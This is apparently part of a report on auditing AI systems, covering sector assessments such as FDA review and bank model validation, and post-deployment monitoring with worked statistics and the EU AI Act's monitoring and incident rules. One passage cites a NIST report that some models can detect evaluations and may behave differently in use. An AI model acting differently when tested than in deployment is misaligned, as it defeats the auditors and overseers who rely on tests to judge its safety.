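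Medical assessors therefore use separate measures for the two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the tool flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 16 of 96, or about 17%. The right balance between the two depends on how missed cases and false alarms affect patients. For sepsis, where delay can be fatal, doctors may tolerate five false alarms for each true one, but they would tolerate far fewer if every alert led to surgery.

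A bank needs to know each applicant's probability of default to decide whether to lend. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank $600 and a default costs it $5,400. If *p* is the probability of default, the bank expects to gain when 600 × (1 − *p*) is larger than 5,400 × *p*, which happens when *p* is below 10%. Now suppose a model assigns a 5% risk to a group of applicants whose true risk is 12%. The bank expects to earn $300 on each loan but loses $120 on average. The model may still have ranked every applicant in the right order, so a measure of ranking could fail to detect this error. The assessor therefore has to check calibration, which means comparing predicted default rates with actual ones.

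For hiring filters, auditors often start with the rates at which the filter selects different groups. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is a sign of possible discrimination. If a filter passes 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women, the rates are 50% and 35%, and the ratio is 0.7, below the 0.8 threshold. Audits under New York City's Local Law 144 report ratios of this kind. But a filter that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1, so the assessor also needs evidence that the filter's scores predict how well people do the job.

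The missing data also differs between fields. A hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, but a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid, and an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. An assessor who used the hospital's methods at the employer would need data on rejected applicants' performance that does not exist.

### FDA review of AI-enabled devices

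The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk and reviews most AI-enabled devices before sale. A manufacturer usually takes one of three routes. In a 510(k) submission, it shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. The De Novo route is for devices with low or moderate risk and no such equivalent. Devices in class III, the highest-risk class, generally need premarket approval (PMA), for which the manufacturer has to show directly that the device is safe and effective.

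For class II devices, the FDA can set special controls, which are requirements for one type of device. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists a recent example for software that analyses images from a swallowable camera capsule. The controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. The FDA first applied this classification in December 2023 and wrote it into the federal code almost three years later. Special controls show how a sector assessment can turn into a compliance check, because once reviewers have worked out the hazards of one such product, they can give the next manufacturer a list of requirements.

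A manufacturer that significantly changes its device ordinarily has to make a new submission, which would be a heavy burden for software retrained every few months. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance from August, the manufacturer can instead describe its intended changes in advance, in a plan that the FDA reviews together with the device. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), manufacturers can do this on all three routes.

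A plan has three parts, which StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* lists as a description of the modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The sepsis company could fill them in as follows:

- **Description of modifications.** The company will retrain the model every quarter on new records from adult wards. The inputs and the intended use will stay the same.
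- **Modification protocol.** The company will test each new version on 5,000 records that it kept out of training, from at least five hospitals. It will release the version only if it catches at least 80% of cases overall and at least 75% in every age group.
- **Impact assessment.** Retraining may improve results in newly added hospitals, but it could make them worse in small hospitals that contribute few records. The company explains how its tests would reveal this.

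If the company later wants to sell the tool for children's wards, it will need a new submission, because the plan doesn't cover that change. The plan sets the thresholds before anyone has seen the results, so the company can't lower them to pass a disappointing version. But the company runs the tests itself, so much depends on whether it follows the protocol honestly.

The FDA's approach to generative AI is less settled. In August 2026 the agency issued a discussion paper asking for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). The proposed framework has two axes: how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this structure but asks for refinements. It notes that generative AI devices range from information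 tools for patients to systems that can initiate clinical orders. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

### The Joint Commission's guidance for hospitals

The FDA reviews the product, but it doesn't visit the ward to see whether there are enough nurses to answer the alerts. That part of the assessment falls to the hospital. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It has seven elements:

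| Element | What a hospital with the sepsis tool might do |
|---|---|
| Policies and governance | Name the committee that can approve the tool or switch it off |
| Patient privacy and transparency | Tell patients that software helps to watch for sepsis |
| Data security and limits on data use | Forbid the company to reuse patient records for other products |
| Ongoing quality monitoring | Compare alerts with final diagnoses every month |
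| Voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events | Share a run of missed cases through a patient safety organisation, without naming the hospital |
| Risk and bias assessment | Test the tool on the hospital's own records, by age, sex and ethnicity |
| Education and training | Teach nurses what the tool cannot detect |

The risk and bias assessment is the part of an audit that depends most on local knowledge. For instance, a sepsis model from the records company Epic did much worse in an outside study than Epic had reported. A hospital can discover such a gap without endangering anyone by testing the tool on last year's patient records before switching on the alerts.

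The guidance is voluntary, and when the two organisations published it, they said playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow. A large teaching hospital probably has the statisticians to follow the guidance, but a rural hospital with 25 beds may have nobody who can, and it may see too few sepsis cases in a year for a useful test. For small hospitals like this, an assessment by the provider or by a group of similar hospitals is likely to be more reliable than their own.

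### Model validation in US banks

Banks have assessed statistical models in a disciplined way for longer than most industries. In the US, a bank generally validates its own models, and government supervisors review how well it does so. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), better known as SR 11-7, was the main reference for 15 years. It attributed model risk to fundamental errors in a model and to people using a sound model for the wrong purpose or without understanding its limits.

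SR 11-7 divided validation into three elements. For a model that predicts defaults on car loans, they could work like this:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the design and the evidence for it. They might ask why the model uses two years of payment history, and whether the training data includes a recession.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** Staff check whether new products, customers or market conditions require a change to the model. They may also benchmark it, which means comparing its estimates with those of an alternative.
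- **Outcomes analysis.** Reviewers compare predictions with what happened. In back-testing, they use a period that the developers did not. If the model predicted defaults on 3% of that period's loans and borrowers defaulted on 5%, the bank has to decide whether the gap exceeds the limit it set beforehand.

All of this work needed "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve defined in 2011 as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. It said that such challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. An analyst whose bonus rises with the number of loans lacks the right incentives, and one who finds a flaw but cannot delay the launch lacks the influence to stop the bank from lending on the flawed model.

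On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with joint guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. It keeps the three elements and effective challenge but gives banks more freedom.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All that the Federal Reserve supervised, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
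| Models | Quantitative methods in general, including some that rely on expert judgement | Complex quantitative methods, but not simple arithmetic, fixed rules, or generative or agentic AI |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose, its changes and the available data |
| Reviewers | Generally staff with no part in developing or using the model | Rigour matters more than the reviewers' place in the organisation, though challengers still need enough independence |
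| Status | Supervisory expectations | No criticism of a bank merely for departing from the guidance |

Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. They can therefore still act against a bank that skips validation and then suffers a large loss, but an examiner who sees the risk a year earlier has weaker grounds for objecting.

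The Federal Reserve's new guidance closely follows the sector view. The Federal Reserve accepts that a similar model may present different risks at two banks, and that practices suitable for one bank may not suit the other. Banks are to give most attention to material models, judged by their purpose and how much of the business depends on them. A model that sets prices for a $10 billion mortgage portfolio would get far more scrutiny than one that forecasts calls to the help desk.

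Banking also shows a weakness of letting the sector define harm. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Under that definition, wrongly rejecting a reliable borrower counts as a little lost income, if at all, although the borrower may lose a house as a result. Other laws forbid discrimination in lending, and banks must obey them regardless of the model guidance. But the agencies removed part of the link between that guidance and those laws. When the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the 2011 guidance, it also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring whose appendix covered compliance as well as the bank's safety.

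### EU product laws for single sectors

When a system is high-risk by what the European Parliament calls the product safety route, the assessment under the product's own law also covers the AI Act's requirements. For the sepsis tool, that law would be the Medical Device Regulation, which classifies software mainly by how much a wrong decision could harm the patient. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A sepsis tool would probably be in one of the two higher classes, so a notified body for medical devices would examine the clinical evidence and the AI requirements in one procedure. The company could keep one technical file for both laws and add the AI procedures to the quality management system it already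 has as a device maker.

Combining the two laws also makes the vaguer common requirements easier to apply. The AI Act requires data that suits the people the system is meant to be used on, but because it covers every field, it cannot describe those people in detail. The medical law requires the company to state which patients the device is for, so the assessor can compare the training data with that group.

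Most of the AI Act's requirements do not apply directly to cars, aircraft, ships and trains. Instead, the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under the laws for those sectors. An aircraft manufacturer may therefore face the AI requirements only as part of aviation rules, in a form that aviation specialists have worked out. The drawback is that the AI requirements do not bind the manufacturer until those specialists have finished. Neither arrangement has been tried yet, because the rules for AI in products start to apply only in August 2028.

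### Eticas's four-layer method

A private auditor has to solve the same problem on a smaller budget. If it designed every audit from scratch, it would spend most of the client's money on definitions. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes how Eticas, an AI auditing firm, separates reusable work from client-specific work.

| Layer | Contents | Reuse |
|---|---|---|
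| 1. Foundations | The audit process, the list of risks, the grading rules and the report format | Every audit |
| 2. Technology-specific core | Tests, measures and severity thresholds for a class of systems, such as large language models | Every audit of that class |
| 3. Sector annexes | Adjustments to layer 2 for a sector whose patterns are strong enough to justify them | None |
| 4. Project | The audit of one system, with its own data and depth of access | None |

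Eticas produces the last two layers for each engagement. An auditor starts with the project and takes what it needs from the first two layers. To audit a bank's chatbot, for example, Eticas wouldn't have to decide again what counts as a leak of personal data or how to measure one.

The paper uses one risk to show how test results become a grade. The test put email addresses into the context of GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and measured how often the model revealed them. With no examples of disclosure in the prompt, it never did. It revealed the address in 51% of trials after one example and in 84% after three. Eticas rates severity from 0 to 5, and these results scored 1, 4 and 5. The final grade, from A to E, follows the worst result, so the model received an E. The three rates average 45%, but that figure would hide the fact that the model revealed nothing in ordinary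 use and revealed the address in more than half of trials after a single example.

The same failure rate can receive different severity scores depending on who is harmed and how. Eticas gives disclosure, where the user put the data into the conversation, the top severity from a rate of 60%. For memorisation, where the model reproduces personal data from its training, the threshold is 30%, because the people concerned do not know they are exposed. Galdon Clavell and colleagues add that in regulated settings a single leak may deserve a higher severity whatever the rate. A sector annex could make this kind of adjustment.

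The paper is incomplete as evidence for sector assessment. Its worked example uses published benchmark figures instead of a client's system, and it demonstrates layer 2, not a sector annex. Eticas also keeps most of its thresholds private. Outsiders can adopt its vocabulary, but they can't check whether its standards are stricter for hospitals than for shops, or whether they ought to be. Still, the division of labour makes sense, and it would let a sector regulator write an annex without having to redesign the rest.

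### The California Chamber of Commerce and the supply of experts

If each field needs its own experts, a single body will struggle to write standards for all of them. The California Chamber of Commerce raised this objection to SB 813 in 2026. The bill would set up a seven-member commission to develop standards for AI auditors. AI is used in health care, finance, transport, education and other specialised fields, and the Chamber argued that "no seven individuals can reasonably be expected to possess the collective expertise" for all of them. It preferred established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of experts over many years.

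The Chamber's point about expertise is sound, but it is a weaker objection to the commission than the Chamber suggests. The seven members can oversee the drafting of a standard without writing it themselves. The bill already required the commission to convene working groups, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested that these groups could draft the individual standards and recommend them to the full commission. The Chamber's alternative also risks delay. Europe's standards organisations have the committees and the experts, but they missed two deadlines for the AI Act. The Chamber may not mind waiting several years, since its members would have to meet the new standards.

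Sector experts are scarce. An assessor of the sepsis tool should understand both intensive care and machine learning, and people who do can usually earn more building such tools than auditing them.

### Gaps, duplicate work and general-purpose models

Critics of the sector approach object that harm crosses the boundaries between regulators. Banking provided a clear example in 2026, when SR 26-2 left out generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, just as banks were starting to use agents that can act on their own. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticised the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns themselves. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported that state attorneys general asked Congress in September to move in the opposite direction from the federal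 agencies.

Part of the gap closed in November, when the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for the agency's examiners. "Super intelligence" is the government's new term for AI. The framework's 16 components include human oversight, testing and a plan for when the system fails. The factors for classifying a use of AI include how serious the decision is, whether anyone can reverse it and how much autonomy the system has. However, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework creates no enforceable standards. An examiner who finds an untested agent may therefore have only general banking law to rely on, even in a sector with some of the world's most experienced model reviewers.

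Medicine also has regulatory gaps. Some academic medical centres build AI models for use on their own patients. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should create a separate framework for these models rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. The gap is larger in hiring, since no US agency reviews hiring software before sale as the FDA reviews devices. A minimum set of common requirements would at least give auditors a starting point where these gaps exist.

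The opposite problem is duplicate work. A company that sells one document-reading model to hospitals, banks and employers may have to explain the same training data to three sets of assessors. Even within banking, several bodies can write their own instructions. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received separate examination questions and risk tiers for AI from their umbrella group in September 2026. The EU's single technical file and Eticas's reusable layers both reduce this burden by taking the shared part out of the sector assessment, which implies that some of an audit should be common to all fields.

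Sector-specific risk assessment suits general-purpose models least well, because it begins with an intended use and they have thousands. Regulators seem to accept this. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and UK officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI in October 2026. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach. Judging by the name, this would be closer to a doctor's licensing exam than to a test of one function, but the agency has so far only asked for comments.

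One option is to assess each product built on a model rather than the model itself. A hospital, for example, can test a chatbot that drafts discharge letters without assessing everything else the underlying model can do. This works as long as the harm arises in the product. It does not help if the model's developer replaces the model and the letters get worse, unless the contract requires the developer to warn the hospital.

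Sector-specific assessment does not address dangers that belong to no sector. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed in June 2026 that qualified outsiders should test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. No bank examiner or hospital committee is responsible for any of these in general, and a model could pass every assessment in medicine and lending while still helping someone spread a disease. Amodei wants regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which suggests that the sector approach could cover these risks if frontier AI development were treated as a sector with its own hazards and experts, though many of those experts currently work for the developers they would have to assess.

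## The case for ongoing monitoring as the core of an audit

Compliance checks and sector assessments describe a system as it was when auditors examined it, but it may harm people later, after the system or its use has changed. In a hospital that uses AI to warn of sepsis, for example, nurses may come to trust the alerts so much that they skip routine checks, the hospital may be treating older patients, and the developer may have released two new versions. Advocates of making ongoing monitoring the core of an audit therefore regard every pre-release test as a prediction, and argue that only evidence from real use can show whether a system is safe now.

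Developers can also tune a product to the test. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars recognised emissions tests and cut exhaust fumes only during those tests. AI systems may do something similar even if no developer intends it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, notes that some models can detect an evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use.

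Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025, reviewed 87 papers and sorted monitoring into six kinds. The examples for the sepsis tool are invented.

| Kind of monitoring | Question | What a hospital might track |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of sepsis cases that the tool catches |
| Operational | Does the service run consistently? | Hours without data from the laboratory |
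| Human factors | Is the system clear to people and of high quality? | Alerts that nurses dismiss without examining the patient |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Attempts to alter a patient's score |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Whether the logs still show the software version |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Antibiotic use in all the hospitals that have the tool |

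Compliance is one row of this table, so supporters of monitoring can include the compliance check in their own scheme. Methods are a harder problem for them. Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methods and even common terms as still at an early stage. A hospital can measure the first row today, but researchers are still looking for good ways to measure the last.

### From baseline to re-audit

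Monitoring starts before release, with a baseline. For the sepsis tool, the baseline might be that it catches 80% of cases and raises 96 alerts per 1,000 patients when 2% of patients have sepsis. If nobody records these figures, staff who later find that the tool catches 70% of cases cannot tell whether it has got worse or has always performed at that level.

The next step is to decide what to log. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) describes a project with a federal agency whose system extracts details, such as the operator's name, from environmental permits. The system's auditors needed a log of version numbers, timestamps, whether each run finished, the system's confidence in each type of detail, and users' corrections. The people running the system had no expertise in machine learning, but with this log they could see which details users corrected most often.

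Corrections are especially useful because they arrive within minutes, while most outcome labels (records of what turned out to be true) take longer. Doctors may settle a sepsis diagnosis within days, but a bank may wait a year or two to see whether a borrower defaults. The sepsis tool's alerts can also make its labels wrong. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never gets worse, the final record may not mention sepsis, and the alert counts as a false alarm. A doctor can estimate how often this happens by rereading a sample of such records.

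While they wait for labels, staff can test the inputs for drift. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes, that can make earlier test results wrong. Banks have long used a measure called the population stability index. Staff divide the readings into bands and find each band's share of the readings now (*a*) and in the baseline (*b*). They then add up (*a* − *b*) × ln(*a*/*b*) over all the bands.

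Suppose that 70% of the readings of one blood value used to be low, 20% medium and 10% high. The laboratory then installs equipment that reports the value in a different unit, and the shares become 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is 0.17 + 0.04 + 0.22 = 0.43. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. Staff could therefore find this fault within days, without knowing which patients had sepsis.

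An input test can raise a false alarm when a flu season shifts the temperature readings. It can also miss a dangerous change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, such as a new infection that causes sepsis with little fever. Only 2% of the patients have sepsis, so the hospital's overall temperature readings would barely change.

Averages can hide a failure in one group of patients. If 90 of every 100 sepsis patients are adults under 85 and the tool catches 82% of them, it could catch only 60% of the older patients and still have an overall sensitivity of 79.8%. Staff who watch only the overall figure would see almost no change from the baseline, so they need separate figures for each group that the sector assessors considered at risk.

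Alert thresholds set the point at which these measurements trigger action, and two levels often work better than one. The hospital might open an investigation when measured sensitivity falls below 75%, and switch the tool off below 65% unless a named doctor decides otherwise. Investigators first have to rule out a measurement fault, such as a change in how doctors record sepsis. If the tool's performance has really fallen, the company can correct the unit, retrain the model, restrict the tool to certain wards or withdraw it. In the US, it can release the retrained version without a new FDA submission only if the change falls within a plan that the agency has already reviewed. After any correction, assessors should test the tool again and record a new baseline.

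### The number of cases needed to detect a fall

Suppose the hospital suspects that the tool's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 70%. Staff want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if sensitivity is still 80%, and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. Statisticians call this a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. The usual approximation for the number of sepsis cases is

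*n* = [*z*₁ √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₀ is the old sensitivity, 0.80, and *p*₁ the suspected one, 0.70. The normal distribution gives *z*₁ = 1.645 for the 5% and *z*₂ = 0.842 for the 80%. The two square roots are 0.400 and 0.458, so the bracket equals 0.658 + 0.386 = 1.044. Its square is 1.089, and dividing by 0.10² gives 108.9, or 109 cases. The staff would raise the alarm if the tool caught 80 or fewer of the 109.

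Only patients who have sepsis count towards the 109. If 2% of patients have it, the hospital needs data on about 109 ÷ 0.02 = 5,450 patients. The size of the fall makes a great difference:

| Sensitivity falls from 80% to | Sepsis cases needed | Patients needed | Time on a ward with 1,000 patients a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29 | 1,450 | About 1.5 years |
| 70% | 109 | 5,450 | About 5.5 years |
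| 75% | 419 | 20,950 | About 21 years |

A large hospital with 20,000 patients a year would collect its 109 cases in a little over three months. A rural hospital with 1,000 would need five and a half years. If the company retrains the model every quarter, those cases would come from about 22 versions. Monitoring would be almost useless there, however carefully the staff did it.

These figures are optimistic, because the formula treats the old sensitivity as known exactly. If the hospital estimated it from 20 cases, of which the tool caught 16, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Checks on subgroups need even more patients. If one sepsis patient in ten belongs to a minority group, the hospital needs about 54,500 patients to detect the same fall within that group.

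Small hospitals can pool their data, but pooled figures can hide a local fault. If one of 30 hospitals changes its laboratory equipment, the group average will hardly move. Each hospital therefore still needs its own input tests, which don't depend on sepsis cases.

Counting incidents is not a practical way to measure very rare harms. If a system causes a certain harm once in 10,000 uses, an organisation needs to monitor about 30,000 uses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It makes more sense to investigate each such event thoroughly, as air accident investigators do, than to wait for enough events to measure a rate.

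### Monitoring as the estimation of risk

The calculation above assumes that staff test once, but in practice they test every month. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the 12 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

Vadlamani and colleagues describe auditing as "monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty". A constraint is a measurable requirement, such as a sensitivity of at least 80%. Because the data are noisy, late and incomplete, the auditor estimates the risk that the system is violating the constraint instead of declaring a pass or a failure. If the risk exceeds a set level, someone intervenes. Developers also use the result in the next update.

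They suggest basing the monitoring on statistical methods for decisions that people make repeatedly as data come in. In one such method, the staff start with a score of 1 and multiply it by 1.5 whenever the tool misses a sepsis case and by 0.875 whenever it catches one. Each factor is the probability of that result at 70% sensitivity divided by its probability at 80%, which gives 30/20 for a miss and 70/80 for a catch. If sensitivity is still 80%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the staff check it. If sensitivity has fallen to 70%, the score reaches 20 after about 110 cases on average, though it can take much longer.

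No statistical method can determine what the constraint should be. Vadlamani and colleagues illustrate this with the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica compared false positive rates (the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flagged) and found the tool biased against Black defendants. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied with a different measure, on which the tool treated racial groups alike.

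Both can be right about the same data. Take two invented groups of 1,000 defendants, in which 500 and 200 people reoffend:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People the tool flags | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 150 | 60 |
| Share of flagged people who do not reoffend | 30% | 30% |
| Share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags | 30% | 7.5% |

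A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but an innocent person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged. More monitoring would measure both figures more precisely, but it wouldn't show which one matters. Someone has to choose the measure before monitoring starts, and for a court or a hospital that choice belongs in the sector assessment.

The statistics have limits too, and Vadlamani and colleagues give their own earlier work on "conformal" fairness as an example. A conformal method has a model give a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. An auditor then checks fairness between groups on held-back data. The guarantee requires the audit data to be exchangeable with the data used to calibrate the method, which roughly means that shuffling the two sets together would make no detectable difference. Data from a hospital whose patients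 have changed since calibration no longer meet that condition. The paper sets out a research programme and does not test it on a live system.

### What an auditor checks

The provider's and the hospital's own staff do most of the monitoring, and the auditor checks whether it would detect a failure. The auditor cannot simply accept the figures the provider collects, because the provider also wants to keep selling the tool.

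The auditor can start by comparing the log with another record. If the hospital admitted 5,450 patients and the log contains 5,100 scores, the auditor should ask about the other 350, since the gaps may fall on days when the laboratory feed failed. The auditor can also recalculate the sensitivity from a sample of patient records, or trace each of ten past alarms to a decision. The most revealing check is probably a drill in which the auditor feeds a copy of the system blood values in the wrong unit and times how long anyone takes to react.

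Monitoring doesn't help if the company hides the records that show problems. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at their highest assurance level to be able to detect such omissions, using methods that include random samples of logs and protected channels for whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

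Vadlamani and colleagues point out that users and independent researchers often see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. A monitoring system with no way to receive complaints would miss what they have seen.

### How fast each claim goes out of date

Monitoring everything all the time would be very expensive, so Brundage and colleagues divide the work at frontier AI developers by speed of change.

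| What changes | Examples | Review |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Governance, safety culture, rules for approving releases, incident response | In depth, once or twice a year |
| The model and decisions about it | Training runs, releases, further training, incidents | After each event |
| The system in use | Behaviour through the developer's programming interface, configuration, drift, patterns of use | Automated and continuous |

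Many safety claims depend on all three rows, and a claim goes out of date as fast as the fastest-changing thing it depends on. For example, the claim that a chatbot will not help anyone make a biological weapon may rest on a manager's authority to block a release, the safety training of the current model, and a filter that screens users' requests. An annual audit can cover the manager's authority well enough, but an engineer could switch off the filter in a minute and make the audit's conclusion wrong.

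Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire before they become outdated, and live certification is one way to do this. Each certificate would list the model version, safety settings and release method it covers, and would define which changes are large enough to require a new evaluation. The developer would also warn the auditor of planned changes. A claim about a severe risk may deserve more frequent review even if little has changed.

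The idea has precedents. Organisations with information security certificates have to maintain their controls continuously, and an aviation company that no longer meets the conditions of its approval must apply to have it amended. AI developers change their products far more often, though, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet an agreed definition of a material change. If the definition is too broad, a developer that updates its model every week will never hold a valid certificate for long, but if it is too narrow, small updates could add up to a very different model without triggering a review.

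### Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up monitoring that suits the technology and its risks. Providers must collect and analyse data on an AI system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The data can come from deployers, who have monitoring duties of their own, or from other sources. Where relevant, providers must also analyse how the AI system interacts with other AI systems.

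The provider writes a monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation, so a compliance auditor can check whether the plan exists. The auditor has little in the Act to judge it by, however, because Article 72 sets no thresholds and no minimum number of cases. Legislators originally wanted a harmonised template, but the European Union's amendment of July 2026 replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to let providers tailor their monitoring. With this flexibility, two companies with similar products may measure quite different things.

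Article 73 covers serious incidents. The provider must report one to the national authority as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the latest dates, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
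| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

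Other laws narrow this duty for the sepsis tool. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because the device laws have their own reporting rules. If the tool contributed to a patient's death, the company would report the death under the medical device law. The maker of the software that ranks job applicants would report under Article 73 if its product turned out to discriminate unlawfully. Some reports go to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority, mainly where one company developed both a general-purpose model and the system built on it.

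Both articles became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the July amendment kept the general start date, except for provisions with their own dates. But the rules that define high-risk systems and the requirements for those systems start later, the first in December 2027. Until then, providers must monitor compliance with requirements that don't yet bind them, a duty that an authority would probably struggle to enforce.

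Guidance on incident reports has been late as well. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the European Commission was still taking comments on a draft and a reporting template until 7 November.

### Monitoring in public reports of AI incidents

It is hard to find out how many organisations monitor their AI systems. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026), Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, for evidence of continuous monitoring and found none in 90.6% of cases.

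Mumtaz and colleagues began with 1,365 records. They kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removed cases such as deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, which left 480. They then used software to search the incident reports for keywords, and coded each incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or insufficient evidence against provisions of the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and NIST's voluntary risk framework. The 90.6% is the share of incidents in which the software found no evidence for the monitoring provision in NIST's framework. For Article 72, they coded 77.1% of incidents as non-compliant.

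These figures depend on what journalists and others chose to write. A reporter covering a wrongful arrest after a false face match has little reason to mention that the police kept monthly error statistics. If reports mention monitoring in half of the cases where it exists, then the 9.4% of reports that mention it would imply that about 19% of the organisations had it. If they mention it in only one case in ten, the same 9.4% would imply 94%. A public report that doesn't mention monitoring therefore cannot show that it was absent, and Mumtaz and colleagues caution that missing documentation may reflect a limit of the reporting.

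The database also contains only failures that became public, so it tends to miss cases where monitoring worked well. If a hospital notices a fault in its sepsis tool and corrects it the same week, nobody is likely to file a record.

Mumtaz and colleagues put most weight on a comparison between incidents that organisations detected through their own monitoring and incidents that others detected. Of the 24 in the first group, 87.5% were fully or partially compliant with Article 72, against 5.3% of the 456 in the second. They warn that the first group is small and may consist of better-run organisations. More fundamentally, they used the method of detection as one indicator of compliance with Article 72, so incidents caught by internal monitoring were already likely to count as compliant. The comparison therefore provides little evidence on whether monitoring improves compliance. Article 72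 also did not apply to anyone when these incidents happened, so "non-compliant" is a loose term for them.

Outsiders such as users, journalists and researchers detected 95% of these incidents. The way the incidents were selected inflates that figure too, but it still shows that many failures become public before the organisation responsible notices or admits them. Researchers could improve on this study by asking the organisations behind, say, 50 of the incidents for their monitoring records from the preceding months and comparing those with the keyword coding.

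### Ignored alerts, privacy and harm that comes first

Monitoring can produce more alerts than anyone will read. A hospital that tests 20 signals every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, can expect about 52 false alarms a year. After a few months, staff may well dismiss a real alert. The hospital can reduce the problem by tracking fewer signals and using methods designed for repeated testing. Each alert also needs a named person who must respond by a set time and has the authority to switch the system off, and an auditor can check whether the hospital follows this arrangement.

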